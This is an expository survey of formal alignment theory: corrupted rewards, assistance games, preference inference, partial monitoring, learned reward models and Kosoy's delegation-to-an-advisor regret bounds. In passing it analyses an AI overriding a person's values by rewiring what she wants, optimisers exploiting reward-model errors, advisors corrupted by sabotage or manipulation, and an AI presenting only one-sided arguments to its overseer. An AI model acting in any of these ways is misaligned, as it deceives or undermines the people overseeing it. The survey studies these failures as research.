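In general, the agent can work out a state's true reward if it can observe that reward from a state known to be safe, or from more than 2q states. In the second case the majority is right, because at most q states are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues prove that if one of these conditions holds for every state, and the agent can get from any state to any other, then the sophisticated agent has sublinear regret. In the proof, the agent explores by random walk, and its expected learning time is at most 4D|A|^(2D)|S|³ steps, where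 D is the diameter, |A| the number of actions and |S| the number of states. With ten states, two actions and a diameter of 10, this bound is about 42 billion steps, so the theorem shows that learning is possible but gives little information about how long it takes.

A majority vote can correct for faulty sensors because a sensor fails only in particular places. It can't correct for a supervisor who is mistaken about showers, because she will give the same wrong answer in every location. Everitt and colleagues accept that this kind of human error needs different assumptions. In Kosoy's delegation schemes, a human instead steers the agent away from corrupt states.

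### Assistance games

People also reveal what they want by what they do. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes alignment as a game between a human and a robot, which researchers now usually call an *assistance game*. Both players get the same reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state, both players' actions, and a parameter θ that represents what the human wants. At the start, θ is drawn from a prior that both players know, but only the human sees its value. At every step, both players see the state, act, and see what the other did. The robot's policy can depend on the states and actions so far, but not on θ or the rewards. Because the players share the reward, the human has a reason to teach the robot about θ, and the robot has a reason to learn.

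In one example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.52, a human working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that assumes she is acting as she would alone will then make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.04, but the robot can infer that she values them almost equally and make 50 of each, worth 50. For this reason, as they prove, acting like an expert working alone is generally not the best way to teach a robot.

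They also reduce the search for the best pair of policies to a problem with a single decision-maker, in which the robot needs to track only the current state and its beliefs about θ. The best pair maximises an average over the prior. As with AIXI, this doesn't by itself limit regret for a particular human.

Some researchers thought such a robot would be immune to corruption, because it uses human actions only as evidence and gains nothing by falsifying them. Everitt and colleagues found a counterexample, which amounts to a case with two rooms. Whenever the robot is in room 2, it sees the human act as if she wanted to stay there. She may want to stay, or she may want to be in room 1 and the robot's camera misreads her whenever they are in room 2. Both hypotheses predict the same movements between the rooms, and nothing the robot can observe from room 1 helps distinguish them. If the robot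 considers a misreading less likely, it will choose room 2 forever, and its regret will be maximal if the camera was at fault.

### Behaviour alone does not fix a reward

Even knowing what a person would do in every situation is not enough to infer their reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide the person into a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into behaviour and so contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer knows only the resulting behaviour, p(R). Every reward function is compatible with that behaviour, because some planner would turn it into that behaviour, for instance one that gives the same behaviour for all reward functions.

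They illustrate this with a game of poker. Alice holds a full house, Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want money and calculate from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want Bob to win because she hopes to seduce him, and take his confidence as a sign that his hand is stronger. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, yet both explain the call.

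When several explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward function together, and they find that some of the shortest descriptions are absurd. One of the simplest pairs describes a person who wants nothing and acts by a fixed rule. Another describes a person whose only wish is to do what she does. Either description is barely longer than a description of the behaviour itself. Every sensible pair also has a twin of nearly the same length, in which the person wants the opposite of everything and consistently acts against those wants. The description that people would accept is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify details such as how much an irrelevant number sways someone's offers for chocolate and for wine. They argue for this last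 point informally and don't prove it.

If every reward function remains possible, the no-free-lunch theorem applies, and an AI that acts on its best guess may suffer at least half of the maximum regret. The observer lacks *normative assumptions* about which rewards are plausible and what counts as a mistake, and no amount of observation can supply them. People evidently share some of these assumptions, since they often agree on when someone is being irrational.

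Armstrong and Mindermann also use regret to define when an AI overrides a person's reward function. An action overrides the function if it puts the person in a situation where her own behaviour has high regret, as measured by that function. A manipulative advertisement does this mildly, and forced brain surgery could do it completely.

An AI that is slightly unsure of a person's values may gain by overriding them. Suppose the person would achieve a value of 50 if left alone. The AI could instead change her so that she wants something very easy to get. The result would be worth 100 by her new standard and 49.9 by her old one. If the AI assigns a 1 per cent probability to the new standard then being her true one, changing her has an expected value of 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 49.9, or about 50.4. This is more than 50, so the AI prefers to change her.

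The definition doesn't capture mental integrity or self-determination, as its authors acknowledge. The comparator is the best outcome the AI could have brought about, so an AI counts as overriding a person if it fails to make her perfectly rational, but not if it rewires her brain to make her a perfect maximiser of her original reward function.

### Kosoy's reply

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy argues that simplicity, when weighed against performance, can tell natural readings of behaviour from contrived ones. She scores a goal as an explanation of someone's behaviour by taking the length of the shortest program that would achieve the goal at least as well as that person does, then subtracting the length of the goal's description. Suppose it takes a million bits to describe how a chess player plays, no shorter program plays as well, and the goal of winning at chess takes 10,000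 bits to describe. That goal scores 990,000. The contrived goal of doing exactly what this player does takes about a million bits to describe, so it scores about zero.

This method rejects goals that merely restate the behaviour. It also rejects the explanation that a chess player wants to lose and keeps winning by mistake, but only because it scores goals by how well the agent achieves them, not by how reliably it fails. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, this is a normative assumption, though most people would accept it. Kosoy's reply is therefore consistent with their theorem, and shows that the assumptions one has to add might be small.

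It is less clear that the best-scoring goal is unique. Kosoy conjectured that if the same ideal policy is optimal for two utility functions, they must be equivalent in a technical sense. She later noted that the conjecture is false as stated, though other versions may be true. She also expects that goals can be inferred reliably only for very capable agents, since there is no natural way to ascribe a goal to a rock. If an agent is less than ideal, an AI may lose as much by getting the agent's goal slightly wrong as it gains by pursuing that goal more skilfully than the agent does.

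### When the needed information never arrives

The theory of *partial monitoring* describes how much regret is unavoidable when the agent doesn't see its reward. In every round, the agent picks an action and the environment picks an outcome. Together they determine a reward and a signal, but the agent sees only the signal. If there are finitely many actions and outcomes, the lowest worst-case regret that any algorithm can guarantee over T rounds either is zero or grows as T^(1/2), T^(2/3) or T, depending on the game and ignoring logarithmic factors.

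| Typical case | Growth of regret | Order of magnitude for a million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One action is best whatever happens | 0 | 0 |
| The agent sees the reward of the action it takes | T^(1/2) | 1,000 |
| The agent must pay to learn which action is better | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| No signal helps to tell which action is better | T | 1,000,000 |

The exponent 2/3 comes from a trade-off. Suppose the pharmacy's program can find out whether parcels arrived on time only by ringing customers, and a day of calls adds as much to its loss as one late parcel. After n days of calls, its estimate of the difference between the couriers is off by about 1/√n, so it may lose about T/√n by relying on the wrong courier afterwards. The total loss, n + T/√n, is smallest when n is of order T^(2/3), and is then of that order too.

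In one game of the last kind, a program packs each order in a red or a blue box. All customers like the same colour. An order in that colour is worth 1 and an order in the other is worth 0, but the program only ever observes "delivered". By the same arithmetic as in the two-button proof, its regret is at least T/2 in one of the two possible worlds. There is no trap here, since the program can switch colours at any time without penalty, but it never finds out which colour customers like.

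Kosoy notes in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that ruling out traps is not enough when rewards are hidden, and she proposes extending partial monitoring to environments with states. She objects to the simpler approach of replacing the hidden utility with its expected value given the agent's observations and then applying the standard theory, because this expectation averages over possible worlds, whereas a regret bound should hold in each one.

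In the example of the courier whose scans may be false, suppose the program assigns equal probability to courier A delivering 95 per cent of parcels on time and to A delivering 60 per cent and falsifying the scans. On average, each use of A is worth 0.775 and each use of B is worth 0.8. "Always B" therefore has no regret in the blended utility, but if A is honest, it delivers 0.15 fewer parcels on time each day, forever, than always using A would.

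In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, Kosoy studies agents that don't perceive their reward but can estimate it at any moment by an experiment, which may be costly. The pharmacy's telephone calls are an experiment in this sense. Because the agent's observations so far no longer determine the reward, she replaces the usual reward function with an *instrumental reward function*. She gives two equivalent definitions of it and derives a regret bound. In 2023 she named a drawback of this approach, which is that there is no simple, natural way to write down such a function for a given purpose. Her alternative is to describe the world's hidden states first and define the reward on those, but this makes it harder to establish which rewards an agent can learn to pursue.

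### The price of asking

*Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling* (Jeon and Van Roy, 2024) studies the *bandit alignment problem*, in which an agent either acts in the environment or asks the human a question in each round. Each question carries a penalty of 1. The agent never sees its reward, and at first it knows neither how the environment works nor what the human prefers. In the paper's main example, an action produces outcome 1 with an unknown probability φ and outcome 0 otherwise. The human's preference for outcome 1 from that action is an unknown number θ between 0 and 1, and the action's expected reward is φθ + (1 − φ)(1 − θ).

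If the agent keeps asking at regular intervals forever, the questions alone make its regret linear. If it explores for a fixed period and then only exploits what it has learned, its regret is also linear, because there is always some chance that it stopped exploring before finding the best action. Jeon and Van Roy see this second pattern in today's practice of training a model on human feedback and then deploying it. The pharmacy's program avoids linear regret only because it makes more calls the longer it is expected to operate.

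Thompson sampling also fails, although it works well in ordinary bandit problems. It chooses each action with a probability equal to the chance that it is the best action. Asking a question would never be the best action for someone who already knew the answers, so the algorithm never asks. Jeon and Van Roy prove that *information-directed sampling* achieves sublinear regret. This method weighs an action's expected loss against what it would reveal about which action is best, so it asks when the information justifies the loss.

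### Learned rewards

Companies that train chatbots can't ask a human to judge every answer, so they collect human judgements on a sample, fit a *reward model* to them, and train the chatbot to score well on the model. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a sufficiently low error on the reward model's data guarantees low regret for a policy that optimises the model. But for any fixed level of error, they found realistic data distributions under which the regret can still be large.

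The reason is that the optimiser may choose answers that hardly occur in the data. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and every possible answer makes up at least a fraction m of the data. If the model's average error is ε, its error on any one answer is at most ε/m, so the answer it rates highest is at most 2ε/m worse than the best one. With ten equally common answers and an average error of 0.001, the chosen answer is at most 0.02 worse than the best. With a million equally common answers, the same average error guarantees nothing, because the model could be completely wrong about a thousand of them. A chatbot that optimises the model's score will tend to find those thousand answers. Developers commonly add a penalty for straying too far from the original chatbot, but Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems persist.

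### People who are still learning

People may not yet know what they like when an AI tries to learn their preferences from their choices. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) gives the example of someone who tries several genres of film before deciding that she enjoys thrillers most. It models such a person as a learner with sublinear regret and studies what an observer can infer from her choices alone. In a bandit problem, the observer can predict that the option she likes best is the one she chose last. If her regret after any number of rounds t is at most f(t), an AI that acts on these predictions has a regret of at most f(T) + 1 over T rounds. This bound is almost the same as hers, so it doesn't guarantee that the AI will do better than she does.

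The AI observer doesn't learn how strong the person's preferences are. Someone who values thrillers at 0.9 and comedies at 0.8 may make the same choices as someone who values them at 0.9 and 0.1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer's total error about the rewards can therefore grow in proportion to time. This would matter if the AI had to choose between a guaranteed comedy and an even chance of a thriller or nothing.

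An observer who knows the sum of the rewards can recover each one if the person's choices are random but favour better options in a known way, and if her estimates of the rewards converge to the truth. Both models assume that people get better at obtaining what they want, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

### Regret bounds for assistance games

Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, give the first efficient learning algorithms with proven guarantees for repeated assistance games. In each of T rounds, the human has a preference θ_t that only she sees. She acts, the assistant sees her action and responds, and both get a reward r between 0 and 1. The assistant learns what the reward was, but without knowing the preference it can't tell what another response would have earned. A policy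 for the human, π_H, assigns an action to each preference, and a policy for the assistant, π_A, assigns a response to each human action. *Assistance regret* compares the two players with the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight:

$$\alpha \max_{\pi_H,\pi_A}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H,\pi_A;\theta_t)\;-\;\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t ,$$

where r_t is the reward they actually get in round t and α is a number between 0 and 1 that lowers the benchmark.

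The guarantee requires nature to fix the whole sequence of preferences before the game begins. With α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, the regret is at most of order T^(3/4), apart from logarithmic factors. If the players agree beforehand on a code that lets the human tell the assistant which policy to use, the bound falls to order T^(1/2), which is the best possible rate.

The factor α weakens this guarantee. If the best pair of policies would earn 0.9 per round, the theorem ensures only that the players' average approaches at least 0.57, so regret against the full benchmark may still grow in proportion to T. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can achieve a larger α in general, unless fast randomised algorithms exist for all problems whose solutions are easy to check. The theorem also requires the human to follow an algorithm that computes policies for both players,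 which real users won't do.

If nature can choose each preference in response to the players' past actions, no algorithm has sublinear regret. Suppose the assistant has to guess which of three preferences is current, and the human has only two signals. In hindsight, a fixed code for the two most frequent preferences would have been right in at least two thirds of the rounds. But because the players randomise independently, nature can always find a preference that they communicate correctly with probability at most one half. Over T rounds, their regret against the full benchmark is therefore at least T/6. With ten preferences and nine signals, the fixed code is right at least 90 per cent of the time, and the players are right less than 63 per cent as often as the code.

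The positive theorem excludes every kind of reaction to the assistant, not only changes of taste meant to defeat it, which are rare. It therefore doesn't cover a viewer whose taste in films shifts because of what the assistant recommends.

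## Handing decisions to a human advisor

An agent can't find out by itself which of two buttons is fatal, but it can watch someone who knows. In 1997, Clouse studied learning agents that ask for help. Twenty years later, Kosoy began proving regret bounds for such agents. These were the first regret bounds meant to guarantee alignment.

In each round of her set-up, the agent either takes an ordinary action or *delegates*. When it delegates, a human *advisor* chooses the action. An action has the same effect on the environment whether the agent or the advisor chooses it. The agent sees what the advisor did and what happened next. For example, the pharmacy's program could let the pharmacist choose the courier for today's parcel and record her choice.

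### Learning from the advisor's choices

Kosoy published the first version in 2017 as *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The advisor knows the environment and the reward, while the agent starts out knowing neither and never sees the reward. This is an assistance game in which the agent can let the advisor act in its place, and the environment doesn't have to be a Markov decision process.

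The advisor need not be perfect. Kosoy allows her to be a *soft maximiser*, someone who takes better actions more often but gives every action some probability. Let σ(a) be the probability that she takes action a, and let L(a) be the share of the total attainable value that a throws away compared with the best action. Kosoy requires

$$\sigma(a)\;\le\;e^{-\beta L(a)}\;\max_b \sigma(b),$$

where β measures how reliably the advisor avoids costly actions. If the agent plans over t rounds, wasting one round costs about 1/t of the total value, while a trap can cost all of it. The theorem requires β to grow faster than t^(2/3) as the horizon gets longer. An advisor who looks only at the next reward, and avoids bad ones with a fixed degree of care, has a β proportional to t in simple environments, which is more than enough.

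The inequality implies that the advisor's most likely action is always the best one. This is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and it lets the agent learn about a reward it never sees. A pharmacist violates the assumption if she uses courier A more often out of habit even though courier B is better. The agent would then wrongly infer that A serves her goal better.

The agent has N hypotheses about the environment, the reward and the advisor, and it drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below t^(−1/3). In each round it estimates the expected loss of every action. If the smallest expected loss is below t^(−1/3)/β, it acts alone, and otherwise it delegates. Over t rounds, the total loss from its own actions is therefore at most about t^(2/3)/β. It delegates on the order of t^(2/3) times, because every delegation is expected to reveal something about which hypothesis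 is true. The loss from each delegation is on the order of 1/β, since the advisor is a soft maximiser and seldom makes mistakes much larger than that, so the total loss from delegating is also about t^(2/3)/β. A lower threshold would make the agent's own mistakes smaller but make it delegate more often, and this threshold balances the two losses.

If β is proportional to t, each of these losses is a t^(−1/3) share of the total value, or about t^(2/3) rounds' worth of reward. The risk of dropping the true hypothesis adds a loss of the same order. This gives the bound of order n^(2/3) that Kosoy reports, where n is the number of rounds. The bound still holds if each delegation slightly reduces the agent's reward. For an infinite list of hypotheses, she proves that the lost share goes to zero, but not how fast.

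### A case with six hypotheses

In reply to questions about this result, Kosoy gave an example with three actions. One gives a reward of 1, one gives 0, and one leads to a trap with reward 0 forever. The agent doesn't know which action is which, so it has six hypotheses, one for each possible assignment. It delegates to the advisor for on the order of t^(2/3) rounds, observes which action the advisor takes most often, and repeats that action from then on.

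Suppose the horizon is a million rounds and β is 50,000. The advisor then takes the best action about 51.25 per cent of the time and the useless one about 48.75 per cent. After 10,000 delegations, she has taken the best action 250 more times on average, and the useless action leads in fewer than one case in a hundred. If the agent then stops delegating and takes the leading action, it gets about 99 per cent of the attainable value. Delegating every round would yield only about 51 per cent, because the advisor wastes nearly half of her rounds.

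The agent delegates this many times because detecting a difference of size d between two frequencies takes on the order of 1/d² observations, and the smallest difference the theorem allows here is of order t^(−1/3). The delegations all come at the beginning because there is only one state outside the trap. With more states, the agent may have to delegate again when it reaches an unfamiliar one. The general proof's bound on delegations is far looser than the example's. It allows about 3.2 million delegations here, which is more than the whole horizon.

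### Why a soft maximiser stays out of traps

One reader of the post saw a contradiction. A soft-maximising advisor takes every action with positive probability, including the one that leads to a trap. An agent that relies on this advisor therefore falls into traps with positive probability, so its regret should grow in proportion to time.

Kosoy answered that this is true of a fixed policy that runs for longer and longer. In her theorem, the policies of both the agent and the advisor depend on the horizon t, and the probability of falling into a trap shrinks as t grows. If this probability were 1/√t, for example, it would be 1 per cent for a task of 10,000 rounds and 0.1 per cent for a task of a million. The expected loss would be at most 100 rounds in the shorter task and 1,000 in the longer one, so this bound grows sublinearly with t. The theorem therefore covers a series of ever longer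 tasks, with a more careful advisor for each, and doesn't guarantee that any one agent stays safe forever.

Total value in this model always lies between 0 and 1, so a trap can reduce it by at most 1, and a sufficiently small risk of a trap is worth taking. This answers another worry, that an agent trying to avoid traps would never stop asking its advisor.

This settles the mathematical question, but the assumption is extreme as a description of people. In the example with six hypotheses, the advisor's probability of choosing the trap must be below e^(−50,000), which has more than 21,000 zeros after the decimal point. Safety requires far less, because an advisor with a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal mistake per delegation would survive 10,000 delegations with a probability of 99 per cent. The required probability is so small because a single number, β, governs both large and small mistakes.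 β has to be large for the advisor's slight preference between harmless actions to show up in her choices, and a β that large makes fatal mistakes almost impossible.

### When the advisor is compromised

The advisor is useful only while her choices reflect her values. In a corrupt state they no longer do, perhaps because someone has sabotaged her communication with the AI, replaced her, or manipulated her. Kosoy's theorem allows for such states if the agent can avoid them for much longer than its horizon while keeping most of the attainable value. The theorem also requires that, before any corruption, the advisor act as if the agent would pursue the worst possible outcome once she was compromised.

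Kosoy considered this condition much too strong, because by the time the advisor is compromised, the agent may have learned enough to notice and to carry on without her. In November 2017 *Improved formalism for corruption in DIRL* relaxed it. The advisor's choices imply how much loss she seems to attribute to each action, with an infinite loss for an action she would never take. The new condition requires the implied losses of any course of action to add up to at least its true losses in the long run. A compromised advisor may therefore underrate the harm of some actions if she overrated the harm of the steps leading to her corruption by enough to compensate. In the simplest case, she would never take the action that corrupts her, so she can be completely unreliable after it.

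### A merely sane advisor

In the discussion of *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, Kosoy said that she starts with as many simplifying assumptions as she needs while keeping some of the core difficulty, then relaxes them one by one. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, October 2017) replaced the soft-maximising advisor with one whose preferences between harmless actions need not be informative to the agent. In exchange, it added the assumptions that the agent sees its reward and that the environment is a finite Markov decision process.

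The 2019 paper states the assumption in its final form. An advisor is *ε-sane* if two things hold in every state:

- She never takes an action that destroys long-term value.
- She takes some optimal action with a probability greater than ε.

Here an action destroys long-term value if the loss it causes does not shrink to zero as the discount factor γ approaches 1. Cancelling the better courier's contract for good does this, but losing a parcel doesn't, because one parcel matters less and less as the horizon grows. An action is optimal in this sense if it is best for every γ close enough to 1.

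An ε-sane advisor may be incompetent. When no action is dangerous, as in a bandit problem, even an advisor who chooses at random is ε-sane for a small enough ε. An agent that always delegated to this advisor would have linear regret, so the agent has to improve on the advisor's choices.

### The algorithm

Kosoy starts from Thompson sampling and adds a rule for when to delegate. The agent begins with N equally probable hypotheses, each describing how the environment responds to actions and how the advisor chooses in each state. The agent then repeats the following steps.

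1. It draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, works out the best policy under that hypothesis, and keeps this policy for T rounds.
2. In each round it looks up the action that the policy recommends. It then checks, for every hypothesis still under consideration, whether the advisor would have any chance of taking that action in the current state.
3. If the answer is yes for every hypothesis, the agent takes the action. If there is even one hypothesis under which she would never take it, the agent delegates.
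4. It updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, using the new state and, after a delegation, the advisor's choice.
5. It discards every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η. If the hypothesis it drew is among them, it spends the rest of the T rounds on actions that pass the check, and delegates when there are none.

The check keeps the agent out of traps as long as the true hypothesis is still under consideration. Any action that passes is then one that the real advisor might take, and she never takes an action that leads to a trap. The agent doesn't need to have seen her take that action in that state before, because it generalises through its hypotheses. The bound therefore depends on the number of hypotheses, not the number of states.

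In the two-button worlds, the agent needs to delegate only once. Suppose it is in world 1, where A is the good button. The advisor would never press A in world 2, so the agent delegates to find out which world it is in. She presses A, which rules out world 2. The advisor also solves the problem of the paranoid agent that never lifts its left arm for fear of hell. She would never lift hers if that fear were justified, so the agent can dismiss the fear once it has seen her lift her arm.

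Delegations are rare because each one is informative. The advisor would take the recommended action with probability more than ε under the hypothesis that the agent drew, but would never take it under some other hypothesis still under consideration. Both hypotheses have probability at least η, so watching her choice is expected to reduce the agent's uncertainty by an amount of order ηε. The initial uncertainty, measured as entropy, is ln N, so the expected number of delegations is at most of order ln N/(ηε).

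The threshold η lets the agent take small risks. Without it, a hypothesis with a probability of one in a trillion could force the agent to delegate. The threshold also creates a chance of at most η(N − 1) that the agent discards the true hypothesis and loses its protection from traps.

### The theorem

For the average regret over the N hypotheses, as a share of total value, Kosoy proves that

$$\text{Regret}\;\le\;C\left(\eta N+\tau/T+\sqrt{\kappa/\eta}+\big(|A|+1/\varepsilon\big)\,\kappa/\eta^{2}\right),$$

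where C is a constant, |A| is the number of actions and τ measures how costly a recoverable mistake can be. The symbol κ stands for T(1 − γ) ln N, which is roughly the share of total value at stake in T rounds times the agent's initial uncertainty. The four terms have separate causes.

| Term | Source of the loss |
|---|---|
| ηN | The agent may discard the true hypothesis |
| τ/T | A policy may leave the agent in a poor but recoverable position when its T rounds end |
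| The square root | The agent may follow the best policy for a wrong hypothesis |
| The last term | The advisor may choose badly when the agent delegates |

If η shrinks in proportion to (1 − γ)^(1/4) and T grows in proportion to (1 − γ)^(−1/4), all four terms are of order (1 − γ)^(1/4). Kosoy then obtains a bound that holds for each hypothesis separately, whichever is true, provided that γ is close enough to 1:

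$$\text{Regret}\;\le\;C\left[N^{6}\ln N\,\Big(\frac1\varepsilon+|A|\Big)(\tau+1)(1-\gamma)\right]^{1/4}.$$

If the effective horizon is n = 1/(1 − γ) rounds, the regret is of order n^(−1/4) as a share of the total value, which equals the value of about n^(3/4) rounds, and the number of delegations is of order n^(1/4). When the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on the share of value lost falls to a tenth of its previous level, and the number of delegations rises about tenfold. Unlike the bound for UCRL2, this bound stays finite when there are traps, because τ counts only mistakes from which the agent can recover.

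The horizon needed for a useful bound grows steeply with the number of hypotheses. With C = 1, two actions, ε = 0.1 and τ = 1, the bound falls below 1, the maximum possible loss, once the horizon exceeds about 1,100 rounds for two hypotheses, 55 million for ten, and about 110 trillion for a hundred. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 10 per cent requires a horizon 10,000 times longer in each case.

The theorem applies only when there are finitely many hypotheses, states and actions, and one of the hypotheses is right about both the environment and the advisor. The designers must also fix η and T in advance for a particular γ, so a program set up for a one-year horizon has no guarantee over a century.

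One step in the 2017 proof removes only the states that the agent can't reach from its starting point. A trap that the agent could enter stays in the model, so this step doesn't limit the result to environments where all states remain reachable.

### Corruption as a trap

In this setting, all the hypotheses share one reward function, so the agent doesn't learn what people value, and the reward it sees may be wrong. The 2017 version therefore includes corrupt states, where neither the reward nor the advisor is reliable. Kosoy assumes that the advisor never takes an action that might lead from an uncorrupted state to a corrupt one, and that the agent can avoid corrupt states while losing almost no reward. For each hypothesis, the algorithm replaces the corrupt states with a state that has reward 0 and can't be escaped. Entering a corrupt state then counts as falling into a trap, and the bound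 of order n^(3/4) still holds.

In the household robot example, the reward sensor may short-circuit in the shower. Under one hypothesis, the high reward there is real, and the robot's owner would sometimes send it in. Under another, the sensor is faulty, and she never would. The robot can't tell from its rewards which hypothesis is true, so it delegates to her and learns over time from her choices whether the shower is safe to enter. Hypotheses may disagree about which states are corrupt, but any two must agree on the reward of a state they both treat as uncorrupted.

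The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Kosoy was a research associate, announced the paper in *New paper* (2019). MIRI pointed out that the protection from traps also covers harmful changes the agent might make to its own program. It added that, under the theorem's assumptions, not even the advisor can lead the agent into a corrupt state. This second guarantee adds little, because the theorem assumes that the advisor never takes an action that could do so.

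### An advisor who makes rare mistakes

The word "never" in the definition of sanity is hard to satisfy. Suppose there are two hypotheses about an action. Under the first, it is the best action available. Under the second, which is true, it leads to a trap, and the advisor takes it by mistake once in a billion times. The algorithm checks only whether the advisor has any chance of taking the action, so the action passes under both hypotheses. The agent then has a one in two chance of drawing the first hypothesis and entering the trap, compared with the advisor's one in a billion.

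This advisor isn't ε-sane, so the theorem still holds. But its guarantee fails badly after a small departure from its assumptions, so it gives little assurance about real people. Kosoy called the requirement unrealistic for humans. She also noted that it excludes the use of AI to prevent catastrophes, which she most wanted to model, because it assumes an advisor who can already avoid every catastrophe. A later variant, which MIRI describes briefly, lets the agent prevent some catastrophes that the advisor couldn't have prevented alone.

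Kosoy also proposed replacing the yes-or-no check with a limit on how far the agent's behaviour may depart from the advisor's. If following the advisor loses long-term value only slowly, a policy close enough to the advisor's can't lose it much faster. This idea is similar to quantilization, and whether it works depends on how the agent knows what the advisor would do. According to *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2025), a common penalty for straying from a trusted policy becomes unreliable for advanced agents that have only a Bayesian model to predict that policy. The paper tested a different measure of distance from the one Kosoy proposed, but Kosoy's agent would also have to learn what the advisor is like.

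### Situations the AI has created

A researcher who commented on the 2018 agenda asked why anyone should expect such an advisor to exist. To know which actions would be catastrophic, the advisor might have to understand much of the AI's reasoning and its model of the world.

Kosoy conceded part of this. An advisor may act sensibly when left alone but not when she has to take over from an AI halfway through a task. Even if the AI had behaved exactly as she would have, she couldn't continue its plan because she wouldn't know what it was. Kosoy suggested that the advisor keep a diary in which she writes down her reasoning as fully as possible. The diary counts as part of the environment, and the AI may assume that writing in it has no side effects. Since the AI takes only actions that the advisor might take, it would have to keep the diary too, and she could read its plans there.

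The researcher replied that the AI may also change the world in ways the advisor doesn't understand. If it is building a nuclear reactor and she knows nothing about reactors, she can't tell which of the next steps are safe. This objection applies to the theorem, which requires the advisor to be sane in every state, including states she would never have reached on her own.

According to Kosoy, the diary covers this case as well. The advisor wouldn't build a reactor without seeing an explanation of how it works. As long as the diary contains no such explanation, she would never build the reactor, so the AI won't either. The researcher observed that requiring the AI to explain its plans is the same as requiring transparency. Kosoy agreed, but saw an advantage in getting transparency from the delegation rule without designing a separate technique for it.

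Another critic imagined an AI that wants to make paperclips and builds a complicated gadget. The advisor doesn't realise that the gadget is a self-replicating nanorobot that will turn everything into paperclips. Kosoy again relied on the advisor's caution, since a sensible person doesn't do complicated things she doesn't understand. She added that the AI can write only explanations that the advisor might have written herself, which gives some protection from manipulation. But she admitted that this isn't enough, because the AI could list all the arguments the advisor might have thought of in favour of a plan and none of the arguments against it. She hoped to strengthen the scheme with ideas from *debate*, a method in which AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge.

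The diary would make the assumption of a sane advisor more plausible, but Kosoy offered it as an idea, without a theorem. It would also prevent the AI from building even a safe reactor if the advisor could never have written a convincing explanation of one. When the critic asked whether the scheme gives any safety beyond having a person review every action, Kosoy replied that the existing version was more or less a way to get such a review with fewer questions.

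### What the agent is compared with

Formally, the comparator in both settings is still the best policy for the true environment. But in delegative reinforcement learning, an optimal action is always among those the advisor takes with a probability greater than ε. The comparator is therefore a policy that she could have followed herself by choosing well every time. Kosoy also proposed a version in which the advisor sometimes takes actions that are only good enough. Regret would then measure how far the agent falls short of the best policy made up of such actions.

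This standard can be far above the advisor's own performance. Suppose a project takes 20 steps and she has a one-in-ten chance of finding the best action at each step. She would get all 20 right once in 10^20 attempts, whereas an agent that has learned the best actions gets all 20 right every time.

The agent can't learn to take actions that the advisor would never take. If a third courier is better than A and B but the pharmacist would never use it, the original theorem doesn't apply to her. In the modified version, the program can have low regret without ever using that courier. The program can learn to take actions that she takes very rarely, but this takes much longer. In the numerical example above, if her chance of taking the best action were one in a million instead of one in ten, the horizon would have to be more than 80,000 times longer for the same guarantee.

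## Regret measured by the user's own values and beliefs

Kosoy's delegation theorems measure regret against the best policy for the true environment, and they require an advisor who knows that environment well enough to avoid its traps. But people who use an AI don't know for certain what environment they are in. Kosoy's next proposal therefore judges the AI by its user's values and beliefs. Over a long enough horizon, the AI must do nearly as well as possible by those values, given what the user knows. Kosoy called such a *subjective regret bound* the natural formal criterion for alignment, or at least the main one. She had written this down by August 2020, when she gave a talk on the accompanying protocol. The programme *discussion days* lists the talk under "learning preferences by asking questions".

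Write β for the user's beliefs, which assign a probability to each possible environment μ, and U for her utility function. The *subjective regret* of a policy π is

$$\text{SubjReg}(\pi)\;=\;\max_{\pi'}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu\sim\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu,\pi'}[U]\;-\;\mathbb{E}_{\mu\sim\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu,\pi}[U].$$

The comparator π′ has to be a single policy for all the environments the user considers possible. It can use her values and beliefs from the start, but any further information has to come from observations. The comparator in the earlier theorems is instead chosen with knowledge of which environment is real.

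For example, a doctor might be sure that exactly one of two drugs will cure a patient. She assigns a probability of 0.7 to drug A and 0.3 to drug B. A cure has a utility of 1 and a failure has a utility of 0. A test would show which drug works but would reduce utility by 0.05.

| Policy | Value by the doctor's beliefs | Subjective regret | Regret against a comparator that knows the drug, if A works | The same, if B works |
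|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test, then give the right drug | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Give A untested | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| Give B untested | 0.30 | 0.65 | 1 | 0 |

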